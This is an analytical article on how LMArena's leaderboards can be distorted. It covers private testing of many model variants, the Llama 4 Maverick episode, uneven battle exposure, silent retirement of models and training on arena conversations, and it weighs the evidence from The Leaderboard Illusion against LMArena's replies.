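They also point to how quickly first place changed hands in the autumn of 2024. A Google model took it on 14 November, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and another Google model a day later. Building a new model takes much longer than a week, so they infer that Google was testing several versions at once. That is plausible, but Google could have prepared several versions for release without hiding the scores of the worse ones.

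### The Aya-Vision test

To measure the effect on the live site, the researchers entered four variants of Aya-Vision, a family of models from Cohere, in March 2025. Two were identical copies of the 8B model, and the other two were different versions of the 32B model that had both been candidates for release. The margins on the gaps below are calculated from the paper's confidence intervals.

| Pair | Scores | Gap | Models ranked between them |
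|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1052 and 1069 | 17 ± 30 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different versions | 1059 and 1097 | 38 ± 34 | 9 |

The 17-point gap could easily be due to chance, since two identical models with these margins of error would end up at least that far apart about one time in four. This supports the researchers' argument that luck alone could put several rivals between two copies of the same model.

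A developer would gain less than the full gap, though. The best estimate of the 8B model's strength is the midpoint, about 1060, so publishing the better copy would have raised its score by eight or nine points. The average gain from testing two copies with these margins is six points.

If the two versions of the 32B model were equally good, a gap as large as 38 points would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one of them. The true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 72 points.

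Despite the name Aya-Vision, the scores almost certainly come from the main text board. The paper attributes four private variants on that board to Cohere's experiments, the same number as in this test, and its count excludes the vision board. The test is therefore direct evidence about text battles only. Chance affects scores in image battles in the same way, but nobody has published a comparable test on Vision Arena.

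Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. The other five worked at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere had a commercial reason to publish criticism of the site, but that doesn't change the arithmetic of picking the best score. The site's operators agree that the effect exists but dispute its size and whether it is a problem.

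### How large is the gain?

The preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the score gain from privately testing several variants and publishing only the best. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but another reports about 50 points from 20. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants can't lower the expected best score.

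The abstract of the final version, published at NeurIPS, gives neither figure. In their conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues present the Aya-Vision test and a different simulation, in which a developer with a slightly weaker family of models overtakes a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival tests one. The simulation shows how the order can change, but it doesn't estimate how many points real developers gained.

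The operators published a point-by-point reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. On private testing, they made these arguments:

- The policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, so it was not secret.
- Any developer may test as many variants as it likes, subject to the site's capacity. Larger companies test more because they build more models. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.
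- The simulated 100-point gain had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena, because it depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.
- The real gain from luck is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.
- The two Aya-Vision-8B scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so they did not show that the model's score was unstable.
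- Any larger gain has to come from a better model, and helping developers find their best model is a good thing.

LMArena also disputed the paper's figures on how much data each developer receives and what training on that data achieves.

The 11-point figure is about right for identical models. The simple calculation in the table above gives 14 points for 50 copies, but it treats every vote as a win or a loss, and ties add less noise. If about 30% of votes are ties or "both bad", the result falls to 12 points. At three points per place, the 11 points that LMArena describes as "minimal" are worth nearly four places.

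How quickly the excess fades depends on whether the operator keeps the votes from the private test. If it does, the excess shrinks in proportion to those votes' share of the total. A 13-point excess from 27 variants with 3,000 votes each falls to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes, and to about one point after 27,000. If the operator counts only votes cast after release, the excess disappears immediately, as Hays and colleagues point out. Before the dispute, LMArena announced a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing". The first published score, which is the one companies announce, could therefore rest largely on the votes that the developer had used to choose the model.

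Both sides are partly right about openness. In March 2024, LMSYS published rules that let developers test a model anonymously, withdraw it, and receive the results privately. But in its reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not. Even a rule open to everyone mainly helps the developers who know how much it allows. According to the researchers, Cohere had never tested a private variant before their study, and they learned only by asking the operators that others were testing several at once.

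### Bias or service?

The disagreement over 11 or 100 points comes largely from mixing luck with real differences between variants. A developer usually has several candidates near the end of training that differ in how they explain things or how much they write. If voters really prefer one, its higher score isn't an error.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that LMArena linked to its reply, criticises the paper's simulation for combining chance errors with real differences in strength between variants. The numbers support this criticism. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. Chance errors with 3,000 votes have a standard deviation of about 6, so nearly all of the simulated gain must come from variants that truly differ in strength.

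Real differences between variants greatly increase the effect of selection on the ranking, but they also make the winner's published score more accurate. Suppose 27 variants have true strengths with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The highest score will be about 42 points above the family's average, of which about 38 are real and 4 are luck. If the variants were identical, the highest score would be 13 points above the average, and all of that would be luck.

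Private testing is useful to someone who wants to know which released model arena voters prefer. The developer tests several versions and releases the one those voters like best, and the score describes that version fairly well.

Whether private testing gives users a better assistant depends on why voters preferred the winning variant. A developer that tests 27 variants can find the one that reads charts most accurately, or the one whose length and tone please voters who don't check the chart. The votes alone are not enough to tell which it has found, and the more variants a developer tests, the more closely its choice will fit the habits of these particular voters. Private testing is therefore most harmful where the earlier assumptions about accuracy and style are weak. Restricting the number of tests would reduce this effect, but it would also leave some better models undiscovered.

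Private testing also raises an issue of fairness between developers. If one company releases the best of 27 candidates and another has time to test only one, the ranking correctly shows which released model voters prefer, but it is poor evidence of which company is better at building models.

The defence of testing as a service also assumes that the public can use the model that won. In April 2025, that assumption failed.

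### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4, the arena entry for its Maverick model was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and was not the model that people could download. According to the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta had tested 27 private variants before it made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard.

Willison (2025) reproduces the operators' statement of 8 April, in which they wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference". They also wrote that Meta's reading of the policy did not match what they expected from developers. They released more than 2,000 battles so that the public could judge the answers, promised to add the downloadable version of Maverick to the arena, and announced that they would change their rules.

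Selection luck played at most a small part in this. Meta had tuned a model for the kind of comparison used in the arena, and voters liked it. Its tone probably won it some votes, since the model fell when LMArena adjusted the text scores for tone and emoji. Yang and Chen still place it in the top ten in their fit of the public battles, although its lead there is only one standard error. The score may well have been a fair measure of the experimental model, but it misled anyone who took it as a measure of the Maverick version they could use.

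### The rules since then

In its reply to the paper, LMArena said that if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel, it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The ten-model threshold is lenient, because with 3,000 votes each, the best of ten identical variants already scores 10 points too high on average, about three-quarters of the excess from 27 variants.

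Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 deals more thoroughly with the kind of switch that happened with Maverick:

- A developer that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release.
- If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again.
- The score is preliminary until the official public release. If the model isn't publicly available within two weeks of the score's appearance, Arena removes it until it can test the public version.
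- The developer must give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

Under these rules, Arena could have removed the experimental Maverick as soon as it noticed the difference. But a small change by a developer may be hard to notice. Software that recognises models by their writing could help check whether the released model is the one people voted on.

The rules do much less to prevent developers from choosing the best of many variants. Arena does not let a developer stop the test of a model that is already public, and it publishes the score regardless of the result. But it still tests unreleased models under code names, and LMArena stated in 2025 that only publicly released models are ranked. A developer can therefore test ten variants and release one, leaving no public record of the other nine. Arena presents testing unreleased models as an improvement on the usual practice, in which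 companies choose between versions without public input. That is a fair description of the testing, but the results for unreleased variants are still private.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Permanent publication would let readers correct for selection, but some developers would stop submitting early versions if every failed experiment stayed public. Yang and Chen propose a lighter requirement, under which the operator would publish the number of candidates the developer tested and a record showing that it fixed the list before seeing any results. With this information, readers would know whether a lead needed to be 15 points or 24.

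Hays and colleagues designed a rule to counter a related tactic, in which a developer puts several copies of a model on the public leaderboard and benefits from whichever ranks highest. In their simulations, based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. Under the rule, each developer ranks its own models, and each model's score is capped at the lowest score of any model the developer ranked above it.

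Under this rule, if Cohere had named the luckier of its two Aya-Vision-8B copies as its favourite, that copy would have kept its 1069 points; if it had named the other, both would have ended up with 1052. Since Cohere couldn't have known which copy would be lucky, the average result is about 1060, the same as for a single entry. An operator could adapt the rule to private variants by having developers name their preferred candidate before testing starts, but this would defeat the purpose of testing for developers who want to find out which candidate people like.

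Counting only votes cast after release seems the best compromise. It removes the luck and still lets developers use private tests to find a model that people prefer. The drawback is a delay. At Vision Arena's early-2026 rate of about a thousand votes a day, a new model that appeared in a fifth of all battles would need about 15 days to reach 3,000. Battles converted from ordinary chats should shorten the wait.

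### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena now earns money from the developers on its leaderboard. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how Arena's users judge their models. Constantin reported in June 2026 that Arena had $100 million in annualized revenue (recent income projected over a full year), more than three times the December level. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use and that the income isn't recurring. A large customer can therefore cut its spending quickly if it is unhappy.

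Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note for investors, describes a conflict of interest in which the same companies pay Arena for private tests before release and compete on its public board. Arena has run more than 300 such tests. Sacra warns that even the appearance of influence could damage the trust Arena's business depends on, but offers no evidence that a payment has ever changed a rank.

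When Arena's founders announced that they were forming a company, they answered this concern by promising that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider" and would faithfully reflect the community's preferences. Arena also called neutrality essential to earning the community's trust. It has a strong commercial reason to keep its promise, since a ranking that companies could buy would soon be worth little to them. Outsiders can partly check whether it does, because the scoring software is public and Arena has released samples of its votes.

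However, money could affect the ranking without anyone changing a score. A company that buys more private tests gets more chances to find a variant that voters like, and more detailed feedback on why they like it. A strict limit on private variants would make the ranking fairer but could reduce Arena's sales. Publishing how many variants each developer tested, and whether it paid for the tests, would cost Arena far less than a limit. It would also let outsiders check whether paying developers rise faster in the ranking than others.

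## Unequal exposure, retired models and training on arena data

Each battle produces a vote, which makes the competing models' scores more precise, and a prompt, which shows their developers what people ask on the site. Some developers get far more votes and prompts than others, so their models' scores stabilize sooner and they have more data for training the next model.

### How often each model appears

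*The Leaderboard Illusion* also measures how often models appeared, using its own record of battles on the main text board in early 2025. For each developer, it finds the model with the largest share of battles on any one day, counting only days with at least 100 recorded battles. The last column of the table shows the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced each figure.

| Developer | Most frequent model | Battles with that model | Rate | Range allowing for chance |
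|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A private variant | 52 of 152 | 34% | 27–42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34% | 25–44% |
| xAI | A private variant | 22 of 100 | 22% | 15–31% |
| Meta | A private variant | 27 of 151 | 18% | 13–25% |
| Reka | A private variant | 5 of 151 | 3.3% | 1–8% |

Each battle compares two models, so if 60 models were sampled equally, each would appear in 3.3% of battles. Reka's model appeared about that often, and the leading Google and OpenAI models appeared ten times as often.

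The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because each rate is the highest of several daily estimates and is therefore too high, just as the best score of several variants is. This affects Google most, since about 25 of its models appeared in the recorded battles, and Reka least, since it had only one. But chance can't explain a gap as large as 3% to 34%. The researchers give no rates for Vision Arena, where they recorded only about 500 battles.

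LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this gives users a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of the best models. This is a sensible policy for a site that relies on volunteers, who might leave if most of the answers came from weak models. But it doesn't fully explain the table, because four of the five models were private variants with no public score. The site also gave new models extra battles, which would account for the high rates of the Google, xAI and Meta variants. Reka's variant was also new, but it was tested in the same month as Meta's 27 variants, which may have taken many of the available battles.

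Extra battles narrow a model's margin of error, though they don't raise its score by themselves. On a board with a thousand votes a day, a model in 34% of battles would collect 3,000 votes in nine days, while a model in 3.3% of battles would need three months, and its developer might have replaced it by then.

Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 still allows extra battles for new and leading public models. It gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't tell whether a rate of 34% would still be possible. Another version of the policy reserves at least 20% of battles for matches between publicly available models. Since every battle must include at least one public model, unreleased models could take one of the two places in the remaining 80% of battles, or up to 40% of all places.

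Exposure on Vision Arena is also uneven. In March 2026, the model with the most votes had about six times as many as the average model. Much of that difference may come from how long each model had been on the site.

### Who receives the prompts

A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt the arena sends to that model. In 2025, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers could ask the arena for 20% of the conversations and votes involving its models. Cohere obtained 43,729 battles under this rule.

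*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its models had been in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Because every prompt goes to two models, Google could have seen up to 38% of all prompts. The abstract of the NeurIPS version keeps both companies' percentages but no longer names the companies.

The researchers also grouped the 243 public models by licence. Anyone can download an open-weight model, though its licence may restrict its use. A fully open-source model has a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

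| Type of model | Number of models | Share of the data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The researchers put open models at 8.8% and counted open-weight models on a separate line. Together the two groups add up to 38.6%. LMArena objected that the 8.8% figure left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and gave an official figure of 40.9% for all open models. The two totals differ by about two percentage points, and the rest of the dispute is about which models to call open.

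On either count, half of the models are open, and they received about two-fifths of the data. The average proprietary model received 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model, a much smaller gap than in the peak daily rates. Some of the gap probably reflects quality, since the site showed its best models more often.

A company can also get more prompts by entering more variants. When Cohere increased its variants in battles from one to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

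### Models that stop appearing

A retired model gets no new votes but may keep its place on the leaderboard. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 models as retired. The 205 models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that means per day or per leaderboard update.

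The researchers describe all 205 models as "silently deprecated", which seems to be an overcount. In their breakdown by licence, about 108 open models disappeared without an announcement, and these made up 64% of all such cases, which implies a total of about 170. The other 35 or so were probably on the official list.

The arena had stopped showing 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

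Under the rules at the time, the operators could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its developer had released two newer models in the same series "and/or" more than three developers offered better models at the same price or less. The researchers point out that "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough. They also question the use of price, since many of these models ran on the site for free. Even if nobody decides to retire an old model, it can end up in fewer battles, because daily votes are limited and new models or private variants that get extra battles leave fewer for the rest.

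In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. Arena's 2026 policy refers to a public list of every model retired from battles, which removes most of the secrecy. The list might still omit models that Arena shows very rarely but hasn't formally retired. The policy gives only examples of reasons for retirement, such as a newer model in the same series, so outsiders can't check whether Arena applies the same rule to everyone.

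### What happens when one of four models retires

Retiring models could distort the ranking if the prompts change afterwards. A simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task demonstrated this. The table shows how often the first model in each pair wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
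| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

The first 1,000 battles came mostly from Task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted towards Task 2. All four models remained active throughout one run, but in another, model D was retired after the first 1,000 battles.

The effect is easiest to follow in a simplified version, with only Task 1 in the first half and only Task 2 in the second. The win rates then produce these rankings:

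| Battles counted | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 only | B | C | A | D |
| Task 2 only | A | D | B | C |
| Both tasks, all models stay | A | B | D | C |
| Both tasks, D retires halfway | B | A | C | D |

D is the worst model on Task 1 but beats B and C easily on Task 2. If D is retired before Task 2 is introduced, it misses those wins, B and C avoid the losses, and A no longer faces its easiest opponent. With all four models present, A leads B by about 9 points. After D is retired, B leads A by about 20, although no model has changed. The models moved in the same directions in the researchers' own simulation, where A and D fell and B and C rose.

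Arena's newer practice of giving every pair equal weight wouldn't fix this. In the simplified version, it still ranks B first and D last, because D has no Task 2 battles to weight.

The simulation shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard, but it uses extreme numbers. B goes from winning 90% of its battles against D to winning 20%, a swing of more than 600 rating points. The researchers did observe that the share of text arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They did not show that this shift, combined with retirement, had changed any real model's position on the leaderboard.

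A rough calculation suggests the effect is modest. Suppose a retired model collected all its votes in April 2023 and does 50 points better against its rivals in other languages than in English. With the language mix of January 2025, its score would be about 10 points higher, which is worth about three places among the top 20 models on the text board. The difference would matter mainly when comparing an old model with a new one.

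In the one real check described earlier, LMSYS brought the March 2023 version of GPT-4 back into battles after several months, and it did as well as before. Operators could repeat this with other retired models. Giving 60 of them 600 new battles each against only current models would take 36,000 votes, about a tenth of what Vision Arena collects in a year at a thousand votes a day. Each new score would have a margin of about 28 points, so the check would catch only large changes. Operators also could not retest models that their developers have shut down.

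Such a check would be particularly useful for Vision Arena because models retired before May 2026 have no votes from the harder battles that Arena now creates from ordinary chats. Their scores therefore reflect an easier mix of questions.

In a second simulation, the researchers restricted which of seven models could be paired with each other. The resulting scores put four models in the wrong order, because too few battles linked them to the others. The researchers warn that heavy retirement could similarly split a real leaderboard into separate groups, but they don't show that it has. A complete split is unlikely while each new model is paired with dozens of established ones.

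### Deleting a model from real votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used real votes to study how much a ranking depends on a single model. In each dataset, they estimated which model's removal would most change the order of the others. They then simulated that removal by deleting all of the model's battles and fitting the scores again.

On Vision Arena, this meant deleting 14% of the votes. Two of the remaining 16 models, which had been two places apart, swapped positions, and no model entered or left the top ten. Chatbot Arena's text ranking changed much more, although the deleted model accounted for only 6% of the votes. Of the remaining 63 models, 28 moved, one by ten places. The researchers counted five changes in the membership of the top ten.

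The text result is less serious than it looks, because many of those models had nearly equal scores. Only about 1.5% of the possible pairs changed order. The researchers also chose the most disruptive model to remove from each dataset, so removing a typical one would usually change the rankings less.

Deleting a model's whole record also differs from retiring the model, because a retired model's votes can stay in the calculation and continue to link its former opponents. The analysis therefore fits best when an operator erases a model completely, for example after discovering that the developer tested one version and released another. It can't detect the problem in the four-model simulation, which comes from battles that never took place.

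Across the datasets, a model's number of battles was the best predictor of how much removing the model would change the ranking, though the correlation was only moderate (0.41). Giving more battles to a few leading models may therefore also make the scores of all the others depend more on results against those few.

### Tests that stand in for the voters

A new model may need days or weeks to collect enough votes for a stable rank. Developers who can't wait use a substitute benchmark, in which a model, instead of voters, judges responses to a fixed set of arena prompts. This is cheap enough to run on every version of a model in development.

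VisionArena-Bench, the test that Chou and colleagues built from 500 VisionArena prompts, is one of these. They kept only English conversations with a single question, grouped them by topic, and drew evenly from the groups. To test a model, they compare its answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. They instruct the judge, GPT-4o, to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in the other two, and then choose one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It judges every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores.

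VisionArena-Bench's rank correlation of 0.97 with Vision Arena's votes is based on 16 models, which form 120 pairs. The test ordered about six of those pairs differently from the human votes. WildVision-Bench, a similar test with a correlation of 0.80, ordered about 18 differently.

Such a high correlation is easier to reach when the models differ widely in strength. These ranged from GPT-4o, which scored 67.7 against GPT-4 Turbo's fixed 50, to a small InternVL2 model, which scored 6.8. The test is less useful for comparing models of similar strength. GPT-4o led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 67.7 to 66.2, with a margin of error of about two points on each score. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Sonnet as the fixed opponent, Gemini led by 87.6 to 86.8.

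The correlation was also measured on models whose developers had not trained them on this test. If developers start selecting or training models to score well with the judge, the test may stop predicting human votes, even if its prompts are still typical of the arena.

### Training on arena conversations

Chou and colleagues also tested whether arena conversations make good training data. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 11B on 100,000 arena conversations with leading models, leaving the part that first processes the image unchanged. They trained another version on 100,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, an older dataset for image chat. The table compares both with Meta's chat version, which Meta trained on more than three million examples.

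| Test | Meta's version | Trained on VisionArena | Trained on LLaVA-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision-Bench | 47.2 | 56.9 | 10.4 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 50.7 | 43.0 | 27.9 |
| HallusionBench (visual illusions and invented details) | 48.6 | 45.2 | 38.7 |
| MME, perception (recognising what is in the image) | 1421.7 | 1437.0 | 1067.6 |

The VisionArena version scored almost ten points higher than Meta's on WildVision-Bench but almost eight points lower on MMMU. A developer who cared only about an arena-style ranking would choose the VisionArena version, though a student with a physics diagram would probably be better off with Meta's.

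The VisionArena version also did much better than the LLaVA-Instruct version on every test, including those with fixed answers, so the conversations taught it some general skills, not just how to score well with a judge. It also couldn't have won on WildVision-Bench just by memorising VisionArena's prompts, since that test uses prompts from another site. The style of its answers may have helped, however, because some of the training conversations contained answers from GPT-4o, which was also the judge on WildVision-Bench. If GPT-4o gives higher ratings to answers that resemble its own, part of the ten-point lead would disappear with a different judge.

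The 2025 audit ran a similar experiment on text. It trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training data that came from the arena. It then compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the text arena, again with GPT-4o as the judge. It also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

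| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. If people had voted the same way as the judge, the gain would have equalled about 200 leaderboard points. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to the arena and don't carry over to general ability.

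MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion because a model can become much better at explaining, planning or following instructions without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model has become a better assistant or has only adapted to the arena's usual prompts and voter preferences. A stronger test would have used open-ended requests from people who had never visited the arena.

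### Does more data give a bigger advantage?

The researchers treat their result as a low estimate, because some companies may have five to ten times as much arena data as the experiment used. But the benefit of adding more data seems to shrink quickly. The first 30% of arena data added 19 points to the win rate, and the next 40% added only seven. At the batch size used, 30% is about 50,000 training examples, slightly more than the number of battles Cohere had obtained from the arena. A small developer could therefore get much of the benefit, and a company with a million prompts, twenty times as many, wouldn't get twenty times the advantage. This inference is tentative because the experiment compared only three versions of the model.

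Large companies still have the advantage of fresh data. Of the prompts that the arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% recurred word for word in January, or 9% if very close matches are counted. A company that sees most of one month's prompts can prepare for some of the next month's. Exact repeats probably matter less in image chat, where users often upload their own photographs, but users still make the same types of request.

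A developer can also use the conversations without training on them, by studying them to decide how much coding, homework or captioning to include in its training data. The researchers think companies probably use arena data in such ways, but they have no direct evidence of it.

Public releases reduce the inequality. Any developer can download the 200,000 VisionArena chats, including those Chou and colleagues used for their training set, but these date from 2024. Arena still shares portions of its data periodically, according to its policy, but companies with models on the site see new prompts as they arrive.

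### Whether a model judge's verdict is good enough

LMArena argued that the text experiment does not support a claim about Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test of 500 prompts with a model judge and no human labels. This objection is right about the size of the effect. Nobody voted on these models, and the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in the win rate on ArenaHard, whose prompts are all in English and harder than average.

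But the arena's operators published ArenaHard, and its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. Developers use it because it predicts arena results. A change that doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard would probably have some effect on human votes.

The correlation can't show how much of the gain would remain, because it was measured across many different models, and a model trained on arena conversations may have learned habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. So the experiment is decent evidence that arena data helps a model in the arena, but poor evidence of how many points it adds.

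The researchers could easily test this directly by entering the three versions in anonymous battles, as they did with the Aya-Vision variants. With 1,000 votes for each version, the gap between any two scores would have a margin of error of about 30 points, small enough to detect even a fifth of the predicted 200-point gain. The same test in image chat, between the VisionArena-trained model and Meta's own version, would show whether people share the judge's preference.
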